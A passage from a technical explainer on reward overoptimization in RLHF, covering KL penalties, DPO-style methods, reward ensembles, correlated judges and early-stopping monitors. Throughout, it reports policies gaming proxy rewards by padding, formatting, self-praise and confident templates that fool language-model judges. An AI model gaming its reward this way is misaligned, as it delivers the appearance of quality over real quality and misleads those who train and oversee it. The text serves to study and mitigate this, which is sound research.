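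The penalty also cannot distinguish between two responses that the reference policy is equally likely to write. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the proxy reward alone then determines which one the trained policy is more likely to write, even if that one is worse.

In the toy model, too, the policy gains b units of style per unit of quality at every λ, so a tighter limit reduces both gains by the same proportion.

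### Overoptimization in direct alignment methods

In practice, a tight limit can even make a policy depend more on style. The evidence comes from DPO and related methods, known as direct alignment methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared three of them. Each minimizes a loss g(z), where

z = λ · log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − λ · log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

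Here y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l is the one they rejected. DPO uses g(z) = −log σ(z), IPO uses (z − 1)², and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z). With a smaller λ, the policy has to move further from the reference policy to reach the same z, so λ still sets the KL budget.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of λ for each method. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. Quality rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. Runs with wide budgets did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. IPO was the method least prone to overoptimization, and the smallest model was more prone to it than the larger ones.

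To measure reliance on length, they regressed log(π/π_ref) on the length of the policy's responses. Length explained more of the variance for smaller models, and for every model size it explained more when the KL budget was smaller. They hypothesize that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget learns the simplest features first.

Length explained a larger share of the change in tightly limited policies, but the total change was smaller, so these policies did not necessarily write the longest summaries. The larger share is still evidence against using tighter limits to prevent style exploitation. In the toy model, the mix of style and quality stays the same as the limit tightens, whereas here it seems to have shifted towards style.

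Rafailov and colleagues also added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This improved length-adjusted results, but overoptimization remained and may have worsened. With small KL budgets, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. These policies were evidently exploiting more than length. GPT-4 may be biased toward longer summaries, which could hide some of the correction's benefit, but that bias would not easily explain the decline in quality at large KL budgets.

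Another problem with direct methods is that their loss only compares labelled responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and raters compared only A and B, preferring each once. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy gives A and B equal probability. This is true of a policy that splits its probability evenly between them, but also of one that always writes C, which no rater has seen. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the same problem can occur with much larger datasets. Tuning λ cannot determine which of these equal-loss solutions training will find.

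### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

A KL penalty fails to prevent exploitation of stylistic bias, which produces common, mild reward errors. It can also fail when errors are very rare and enormous, a problem Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward level M and any positive ε, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

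The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of responses that score above it to c/t. These responses then add at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log((c/t) / P(reward > t))

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For example, suppose the reference policy's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and take c = 1. When t is 1,000, the policy raises that chance from one in a billion to one in a thousand, which adds at least 1 to the average reward with a divergence of 0.013 nats. When t is a million, it gets at least the same gain with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. If the chance were exp(−t), the divergence would stay near 1 nat however large t became.

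When true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy cannot be much better than it, so almost all of its extra reward is error. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow without limit, in which case quality could also improve. They are more worried about programs that adjust λ to hold the divergence at a target. A policy can then keep raising its reward by making its rare errors more extreme, and it may lose ordinary quality to stay at the target. Capping the reward of each response rules out the problem in both cases.

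Kwa and colleagues measured two reward models and found mostly light tails. The one ambiguous result came from random strings of tokens, which a policy that starts from a working chat model rarely writes. Heavy tails are also a poor explanation for style exploitation, because a reward model that overrates every answer with headings by 0.85 has no extreme scores.

### Constraints other than KL divergence

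KL divergence measures distance from the reference policy, but overoptimization depends on how accurate the reward is. Several newer methods try to keep the policy where the reward is accurate.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, train one model to predict both the reward and the next token in the reward model's training data. Their method treats a token as unsupported if it would essentially never occur at that point in the data. It gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves other values unchanged. When they paired policy outputs with the initial model's responses, the proxy agreed with a gold model on 75.9 percent of pairs if the outputs contained only supported tokens. Agreement fell to 58.1 percent, not far above chance, if the outputs contained unsupported ones.

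Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compress each response into a representation that keeps only what helps predict preference labels. Across four language models and 15 datasets, exploitative responses were outliers in this representation, far from the responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. Their method penalizes that distance, so the policy can change individual tokens as long as the overall response stays typical of the original model.

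A third approach looks at how sharply the reward changes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large change in reward. They subtract a multiple of the squared gradient of the training objective, which steers the policy towards flatter regions:

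maximize J − γ‖∇J‖²

J is the average proxy reward, and γ sets the strength of the constraint. In one run, a small model learned to fool a language-model judge on school-level math problems, and the gradient grew sharply as the model's true accuracy collapsed. Regularization prevented the collapse. Ackermann and colleagues report that their method beat a KL penalty in GPT-judged comparisons and kept models from focusing on format when a rule-based reward gave credit for it. They also found that an existing technique, periodically resetting the reference policy during training, led to flatter regions and more accurate rewards.

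All three methods address extremal failures better than they address biased labels. Headings and long answers are common in preference data, so Dai and colleagues' method would treat them as supported. If raters favour length, then length helps predict their labels, so Miao and colleagues' representation may keep it. A steady preference for longer answers also produces a gentle slope in the reward rather than a narrow peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that their method avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong.

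A constraint on the unwanted feature itself is better suited to preventing style exploitation. One of the methods in *IR³* (2026) sets a ceiling on a measured hacking score. The penalty grows while the score is above the ceiling and relaxes once it falls back below. A developer could apply the same scheme to unearned length or formatting without restricting other changes. Like the correction Shapira and colleagues proposed for sycophancy, it works only as well as the detector, and the developer has to know which feature to measure.

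### How quickly exploitation spreads

Early stopping also depends on noticing the problem in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much time a developer might have. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from a language-model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response showed a chosen style. The judge's score without the bonus served as the clean reward. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step at which the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the style had both passed a threshold.

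Six of the eight runs led to exploitation. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of finding the style in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the style was more common in successful responses.

| Task | Style that earned a bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
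| Following instructions | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

In five of the six runs, use of the style rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps of onset. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. Even when told to use the format, the model succeeded only 66 percent of the time. The damage to performance could be large. Training without a bonus raised the score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

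The styles that accompanied good answers tended to appear first. Stopping at step 200 would have avoided self-praise but not the blessing phrases. This makes early stopping less promising as a remedy for length, since longer answers are often better. Six runs with one small model can only suggest this pattern, and none of them rewarded length.

The step at which exploitation begins also varies with the training setup, so a developer cannot simply reuse the step from an earlier run. *SimHack* (2026) followed 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, using 33 training recipes. A model's initial tendency to exploit the reward was not enough to predict when exploitation would begin, because the recipe and chance also affected the timing. Sampling more responses per prompt and ordering the problems from easy to hard each made exploitation begin sooner. There is no obvious reason why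 the timing of style exploitation would be more predictable, although cheating on code differs from padding an answer.

### Choosing a stopping point without a gold reward

Outside an experiment, the developer has no gold curve, and the signals from training itself are poor substitutes. The proxy reward keeps rising during overoptimization. In the DPO and SLiC runs, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a policy's quality and how accurately it ranked the labelled responses.

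The developer therefore needs an outside evaluation at regular checkpoints. Careful raters can compare each checkpoint's responses with the reference policy's on a fixed set of prompts, under the conditions used for the expert audit. If the raters or a model judge share the reward's bias, their scores will keep rising with the reward, and the developer will stop too late.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping training after two consecutive falls in the outside evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. The paper tests this rule on simulated training curves, 60 percent of which peaked and then declined.

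| Stopping rule | Declining runs it stopped | Healthy runs it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in the evaluation | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| A fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% |
| A plateau in the training loss | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The comparison shows why a fixed stopping time wastes useful training, but the first rule's near-perfect figures reflect how little noise the simulated curves had. Real evaluations are noisier. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints' win rates has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a small fall may be chance. If quality is flat and the noise is independent, three successive scores will fall twice in a row one time in six. Stopping on a plateau does little harm, but noise can also trigger the rule while quality is still slowly improving.

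The checks also have to be frequent. In the simulation, evaluating every 5 percent of the run saved 24 percent of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30 percent saved less than 1 percent. Styles spread so fast in the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues that checkpoints 100 steps apart could miss most of the change.

Gao and colleagues' formula can help decide where to look for the peak in quality. Dividing the reinforcement learning formula by d, the square root of the KL divergence, gives a straight line in log d, R/d = α − β log d. Suppose raters measure a quality gain of 0.69 at 4 nats and 0.97 at 16 nats. The line through these points has α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, and predicts a peak near 55 nats. If the second measurement were 5 percent lower, at 0.92, the predicted peak would move to 34 nats. Under the original fit, stopping at 34 nats would still capture about 98 percent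 of the best gain.

The choice of formula matters more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d fitted their results about as well as the logarithmic formula. A quadratic fitted to the same two original points predicts a peak at 19 nats instead of 55. The developer can use both predictions to place further checkpoints, but should decide when to stop based on the raters' judgements at those checkpoints.

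Other signals can supplement the raters between checkpoints. Miao and colleagues propose tracking the share of responses that are statistical outliers in their reward model's representation, at a significance level of 1 percent. If their statistical assumptions hold, the test will flag about 1 percent of ordinary responses by chance, so a share well above that is a reason to pause training. The test can detect unfamiliar responses, but it may miss a familiar style that is becoming more common.

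Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs and compares early responses with late ones to estimate when a shortcut appeared. Without seeing the clean reward, the agent estimated the onset to within 20 steps on average across the six runs. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the shortcut in three of those runs. Because the agent needs late responses for comparison, it is better suited to choosing which checkpoint to return to than to stopping a run as soon as a shortcut appears.

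### What early stopping gives up

Early stopping halts everything the policy is learning, including skills that are still improving. According to Ackermann and colleagues, a KL penalty also slows training and limits how much the policy can learn, and some recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large reasoning projects that trained successfully without the penalty, and one project's developers argued that a large divergence is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. These projects could do without the penalty because a confident tone doesn't affect a program that checks a final answer. Dropping it is riskier with a learned reward or a model judge.

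The paper calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty reward but "does not repair the proxy itself". In the toy model with a bias of 0.5, the best stopping point is t = 2, for a gain of 1. If the developer halves the bias but keeps the old limit, the gain rises to 1.75, while moving the limit to t = 8 would raise it to 4. Keeping the old limit therefore loses more than half of the improvement that the better labels make possible.

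## Using several reward models instead of one

A KL penalty restrains the policy whether or not the reward is accurate for the responses the policy is moving towards. A reward ensemble is meant to estimate that accuracy. The developer trains several reward models and, in most versions, lowers the reward of any response they disagree on, because disagreement means at least one of them is wrong. This works against errors that only some of the models make, but style exploitation often depends on errors they all share.

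### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores r₁, …, r_k that k reward models give to the same response:

mean reward = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst-case reward = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalized reward = mean − c · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and c sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose five reward models score three answers to the sleep question, and c is 0.5.

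| Answer | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 4.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Padded and formatted | 1.8, 1.9, 1.7, 1.8, 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

One model badly overrates the off-topic answer, which raises that answer's mean score above the sound answer's. Both conservative rules rank the off-topic answer last. But all five models overrate the padded answer by about the same amount, so it ranks first under every rule.

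A weight c that suits one set of reward models may fail with another, because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. With c at 0.1, the off-topic answer would still beat the sound one, by 1.1 to 1.0. If every score were twice as large, the same weight would put the sound answer ahead, because doubling the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, identify another problem with using the worst-case reward. Preference labels determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each reward model's scores can be offset by a different constant. If one model's scores are ten points below the others', the worst-case reward is always that model's score, and the ensemble acts as a single reward model. The mean avoids this problem because adding a constant to one model's scores raises the mean equally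 for every response to the prompt. They add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each labelled pair, which keeps every model's scores centred near zero.

### Five reward models and a gold standard

Coste and colleagues' experiment is three years old and used small models, but later work still uses it as the reference point. It follows the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The experimenters kept one version of the data with these labels and made another with 25 percent of them flipped at random. They then trained five proxy reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of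 the tests used proxies with 44 million.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score above the single-model average by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalized rewards showed no overoptimization with either kind of label, but the mean reward did when the labels were noisy.

A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where the scale's zero is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. By the gold model's scores, the variance-penalized ensemble's answers beat a single model's on 57.2 percent of prompts with clean labels and 58.2 percent with noisy ones. This advantage looks far smaller than a 75 percent gain, and label noise hardly changes it.

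In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not remove it without a KL penalty. Under 25 percent noise, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and Coste and colleagues report a significant loss of performance at that setting. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty behaves like early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent the decline also prevented much of the improvement. Of the coefficients tested, 0.01 also gave the single models their best final score, even though some overoptimization remained, so eliminating every decline may produce a worse policy.

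Ensembles of four or five reward models did better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five. Larger reward models and more data also helped, and using an ensemble added to those gains.

Coste and colleagues did not measure style in the experiment, but they print a few sample answers. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model gave a long answer that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Coste and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour long answers regardless of content. The policies trained on conservative ensembles repeated themselves less but still wrote a full paragraph, and one placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. Samples from a couple of prompts are only weak evidence that the ensembles curbed the worst padding more than they made the answers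 concise.

### Stylistic hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues ran a similar test on human preference labels and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch and fine-tuned each version five times, varying the random seed each time. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

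Separate pretraining made the reward models more diverse. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57 percent of the time if they shared pretraining and 40 percent if they did not. The more diverse ensembles also worked better. With best-of-64 on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model rated the selected summary above the starting policy's 85.3 percent of the time when a single model made the selection, 87.3 percent when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90.0 percent when an ensemble with separate pretraining did. The ensemble figures use the mean reward, which usually did about as well as the conservative rules or better. The worst-case reward, for example, reached 88.3 percent with separate pretraining.

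Reinforcement learning still produced overoptimization. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score on a dialogue task after training against the smallest reward models. The ensembles use the mean reward.

| Reward used in training | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five models, shared pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five models, separate pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

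Pretraining the reward models separately let the developer optimize harder before quality fell, and it made the fall much smaller, but optimization still needed a limit. With larger reward models, quality fell less or not at all over the same range of optimization.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in style that set the trained policies apart from both the reference policy and the labelled data. They found several that the diverse ensembles did not prevent:

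| Task | Change after training on the ensemble | Pattern in the labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Answers in list format rose to about 50% | About 8% of preferred and rejected answers alike |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Longest passage shared with the source doubled | Slight preference for copying |
| News summaries, trained for factual consistency | Summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers | No preference labels used |

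In the news task, the reward came from models that check whether a summary follows from its source. A short, vague summary can easily avoid contradicting its source, and every model in the ensemble rewarded such summaries.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Coste and colleagues added label errors that were unrelated to the content of the responses, so the errors largely cancel out across thousands of labels. The remaining error depends partly on which flipped labels each reward model memorizes, which varies with its seed. With the added errors, the five models disagreed much more from the start of training. Optimizing their mean reward then increased the variance of their scores by about 2.5 times, compared with only about 20 percent when optimizing the variance-penalized reward. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding responses that some of the models overrated.

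Averaging removes only part of the damage, though, because all five models learned from the same roughly 11,500 flipped labels. It evens out differences in how the models respond to those labels, but it can't correct an error they all share. If the flips happened to favour some rare feature, every model could learn to favour it too.

The reward models disagree much less when the error is a stylistic bias in the labels. If raters choose as though quality were q + bs, each model learns roughly q + bs whatever its seed, so averaging the models doesn't remove the bias. The length and copying results fit this explanation, since the labels already slightly favored longer summaries and copied text, and optimization amplified that preference.

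Raters' labels showed no overall preference for lists, so the policy's lists need another explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The news summaries also became vague, even though no preference labels were involved. Better preference labels would therefore not remove every shared error, although comparisons of the policy's own list-heavy answers might correct the one that favors lists.

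The choice of judge also affected what each experiment could detect. If the 7-billion-parameter gold model scored long answers higher, padding would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues could see part of this effect because they used two judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same labels as the ensembles. The other was PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on those labels, and its ratings showed more reward hacking.

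### How correlation limits an ensemble

A 2026 analysis puts numbers on the difference between individual and shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges, which may be reward models or language models asked to grade. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of their summed errors contains J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the error variance of the mean:

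σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five judges, the variance of the average score is 0.2σ² if ρ = 0 and 0.84σ² if ρ = 0.8, which is barely better than the σ² of a single judge. Adding more judges would not help much, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ², here 0.8σ². For the same reason, 1,000 raters in correlated groups are worth only a few dozen independent ones.

The formula for expected disagreement, measured by the variance among the judges' scores, is

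σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

This assumes that the judges use the same zero point on each prompt. The two quantities add up to σ², so for a given σ², judges disagree less when their average is less reliable.

| | One judge | Five judges, ρ = 0 | Five judges, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance of the mean | σ² | 0.2σ² | 0.84σ² |
| Expected disagreement | – | 0.8σ² | 0.16σ² |
| Equivalent number of independent judges | 1 | 5 | 1.2 |
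| Gain in quality from selecting at 2 standard deviations | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.47 |

The last row uses the regressional example, in which quality and a single judge's error are independent and each have variance 1. Using five independent judges closes most of the gap between 1.41 and the 2 that a perfect proxy would give, while using five highly correlated judges closes about a tenth of it.

Stronger optimization makes the remaining error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab prove that when best-of-n selects by the mean score and the errors have light enough tails, the selected response's expected overrating is at most √(2v log n), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here v is the error variance of the mean. With σ = 1 and n = 32, the limit is 1.18 for the independent judges and 2.41 for the correlated ones. At n = 1,000, the limits are 1.66 and 3.41. Actual overrating can be smaller, but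 a developer who relies on correlated judges has more reason to keep n low.

Afrin and Shihab also estimated the correlation among four real reward models, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, and found that together they were worth only about 1.5 independent models. Such an ensemble can reduce overrating much more than it improves the selected responses. With best-of-32, moving from one reward model to these four cut the overrating of selected responses from 1.19 to 0.80 with one text generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The quality gap between the selected and best available responses fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

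A separate test used school-level math problems with known answers, so scoring did not depend on a model's rating of quality. Choosing among 32 candidates by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer on 10.0 percent of problems, and the worst-case and variance-penalized rules each gave one on 10.8 percent. The test had only 120 problems, so this is a difference of one correct answer. The generator rarely produced a correct solution, which limits what the test shows about stronger systems.

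### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

If shared errors are the problem, a developer might hope to find them by studying the judges' scores more closely. Afrin and Shihab prove that this cannot work without further assumptions. Apart from a constant offset for each prompt, judge j's score for a response is

score_j = q + e_j

where q is true quality and e_j is the judge's error. Now take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero across them. Add h to the quality of every response and subtract it from every judge's error:

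score_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h)

Every score and every difference between judges stays the same, so no calculation based on the scores can distinguish the two cases, even with unlimited responses and judges. In the sleep example, we would see five scores of about 1.8 whether the padded answer deserved 1.8 or it deserved 0.7 and all five judges overrated it by 1.1.

The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as expert judgements or checkable answers, and another model is a poor substitute. If its errors are independent of the ensemble's, subtracting its score from each member's score adds the same noise to every estimated error, which makes the members look more correlated than they are. If it shares their biases, the subtraction removes part of the error they have in common. The estimate of 1.5 independent models came from a comparison with a held-out Llama-based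 reward model, so it could be too low or too high.

Two outside measures would solve the noise problem if their errors were independent of each other and of the judges' errors, because independent errors cancel in the covariance. This condition is hard to meet. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out models, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that scored higher on one model tended to score lower on the other.

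### Judges from different model families

One way to try to avoid shared errors is to use models from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used four language models as judges: the current version of the policy itself, built on Qwen3-4B, and fixed copies of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The policy solved school-level math problems. Each judge saw a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the average log probability that the judges assigned to "yes".

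With the policy as its own judge, accuracy initially rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost matching a policy trained on the true answers. But as training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer and presenting it as the only logical conclusion, with a confident tone in place of reasoning. Using all four judges made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as the policy found similar templates that most of the judges accepted.

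Averaging logarithms is already a fairly conservative rule. If three judges give a solution a 99 percent chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1 percent, the average is −1.16. A solution that all four give a 50 percent chance scores higher, at −0.69. One very low probability can therefore outweigh three high ones, so it is hard to blame the collapse on the rule letting three judges outvote the fourth.

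These judges were prompted models that had not been trained on a common set of preference labels, so the result is a different kind of evidence from the reward hacks that survived in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the problem to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever is asserted. If they are right, models from separate developers can share a bias toward confident wording that did not come from a shared preference dataset.

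Giving the single judge some true answers helped where adding judges did not. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge was given the true answers for 10 percent of the training prompts, and declined slightly when it was given them for only 1 percent. Style has no correct answers to give a judge, however, and the experiment did not test whether a similarly small share of expert judgements would stop a policy from padding its answers.

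### Alternatives with a single reward model

An ensemble of five reward models scores every response five times during training. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model takes fairly little compute, but the more effective ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment required pretraining each model separately, which few developers could afford for large models.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, try to get the benefit of several reward models while running only one. They start from a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, copy parts of it into eight "experts", and train the result on preference labels as a reward model in which one expert is always active and the others specialize. They then merge all eight into a single model by averaging their weights. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, their best versions generally earned higher gold scores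 than ensembles of four separate reward models under the mean, worst-case and variance-penalized rules. The gold score still fell after its peak. The gold model also learned from the same preference labels as the proxies and may have absorbed the same stylistic bias, which makes the comparison less independent.

Another approach makes one reward model deliberately pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, begin with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly look for responses that it may be overrating. At each step they use best-of-n to pick the responses it likes most, then adjust the model to minimize

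(average reward of the picked responses − average reward of reference responses) + w · (loss on the preference labels)

The part in brackets lowers the scores of the responses that the model scores highest. The weight w keeps the model consistent with the labels, which prevents it from lowering every score. An overrated response therefore loses its high score unless the labels support it.

They tested this on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models. A language model judged how often each policy's summaries beat human-written ones:

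| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training failed badly with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic reward makes the penalty unnecessary. The result also shows that a policy can move far from the reference policy and still perform well. But the ordinary reward with a KL penalty did almost as well, so on this measure pessimism replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. The advantage was larger in writing positive film reviews, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 percent and the ordinary reward with a penalty scored 91.8 percent.

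Xu and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, their method does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy whose responses the dataset covers. The proof assumes that raters' choices follow the true reward. If raters are swayed by length, the labels follow q + bs, and the guarantee applies to that quantity, not quality. A reward model that marked down long answers would fit the labels worse, so the term that prevents excessive pessimism would also preserve the raters' bias. The win rates do not show whether this happened, because the judge may also favor longer summaries.

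## Dividing effort between labels and optimization limits

Reward ensembles do not correct errors that all their reward models share, so a developer still has to choose between paying for better labels and limiting optimization more carefully. Experiments comparing the two are easy to misread because cleaner labels also change how strongly training optimizes.

### Matching runs by KL divergence and by cost

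Suppose careless raters flip a quarter of the labels in the sleep example. The true 70–30 preference for long answers then appears as 60–40, and the reward advantage of long answers falls from 0.85 to 0.41. With λ at 0.5 and a reference policy that writes long answers 20 percent of the time, the best policy writes them 36 percent of the time. If the developer removes the flips and leaves λ alone, that share rises to 58 percent and the KL divergence rises from 0.07 to 0.34 nats. Comparing the two runs at the same λ might suggest that clean labels cause padding. Raising λ to about 1.04 with the clean labels would give the same policy as the noisy labels gave at 0.5.

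A fair comparison therefore plots quality against measured KL divergence for each set of labels. The coefficient is a poor substitute for measured divergence, particularly in DPO. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that DPO's coefficient equals λ divided by the raters' noise scale and also multiplies every gradient. A small coefficient is supposed to let the policy move further, but at a fixed learning rate it also shrinks each step. In runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the divergence was 0.54 nats per token with a coefficient of 0.01 and 0.83 with 0.002, but it barely moved with much smaller values. Runs with almost identical loss curves could differ several-fold in KL divergence. Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent, which makes the coefficient's effect on step size easy to see. The adaptive optimizers most developers use partly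 hide it.

The comparison should also match total cost. A KL penalty costs nothing to apply, but finding a good coefficient takes several training runs and an evaluation of each. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a token-weighted version of DPO, tried seven coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.002. Standard DPO did best near 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that, while the token-weighted version kept improving as the coefficient fell. A developer using standard DPO therefore needs a fairly fine search, and may have to repeat it whenever the labels change.

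The toy model of stylistic bias illustrates matching by KL divergence. Moving the mean of a standard normal variable by t gives a KL divergence of t²/2 nats from the original distribution. The policy moves quality by t and style by bt, so its KL divergence is t²(1 + b²)/2.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain with b = 0.5 | Gain with b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 2.27 |
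| 16 | −1.34 | 3.61 |
| 34 | −6.22 | 4.00 |

Halving the bias adds about 0.2 at half a nat and nearly 5 at 16 nats. Better labels are therefore worth more to a developer who plans to optimize hard, and one who will only optimize lightly may not need to pay for them.

### How much improvement a set of labels can support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ask how the KL budget should depend on the number of labels. Their theoretical model has a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. For any policy, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

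σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof gives two upper bounds on the policy's gain. First, a policy within K nats of the reference policy can gain at most σ√(2K), which is the minimum of K/t + tσ²/2 over positive t, reached at t = √(2K)/σ. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels give no information about the rest. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those relevant responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

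For large datasets, σ√(2 · min(K, log pM)) is a good enough approximation:

| pM | K = 4 | K = 9.2 | K = 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.83σ | 4.29σ | 4.29σ |
| 100,000 | 2.83σ | 4.29σ | 4.80σ |

With a budget of 4 nats, ten times as many labels don't change the ceiling, because the KL limit determines it. With a larger budget, they raise it from 4.29σ to 4.80σ, or 12 percent. If p is 0.1, that increase takes 900,000 additional comparisons, which would cost $900,000 at a dollar each. Increasing the budget from 4 to 9.2 nats with the original labels raises the ceiling by 52 percent.

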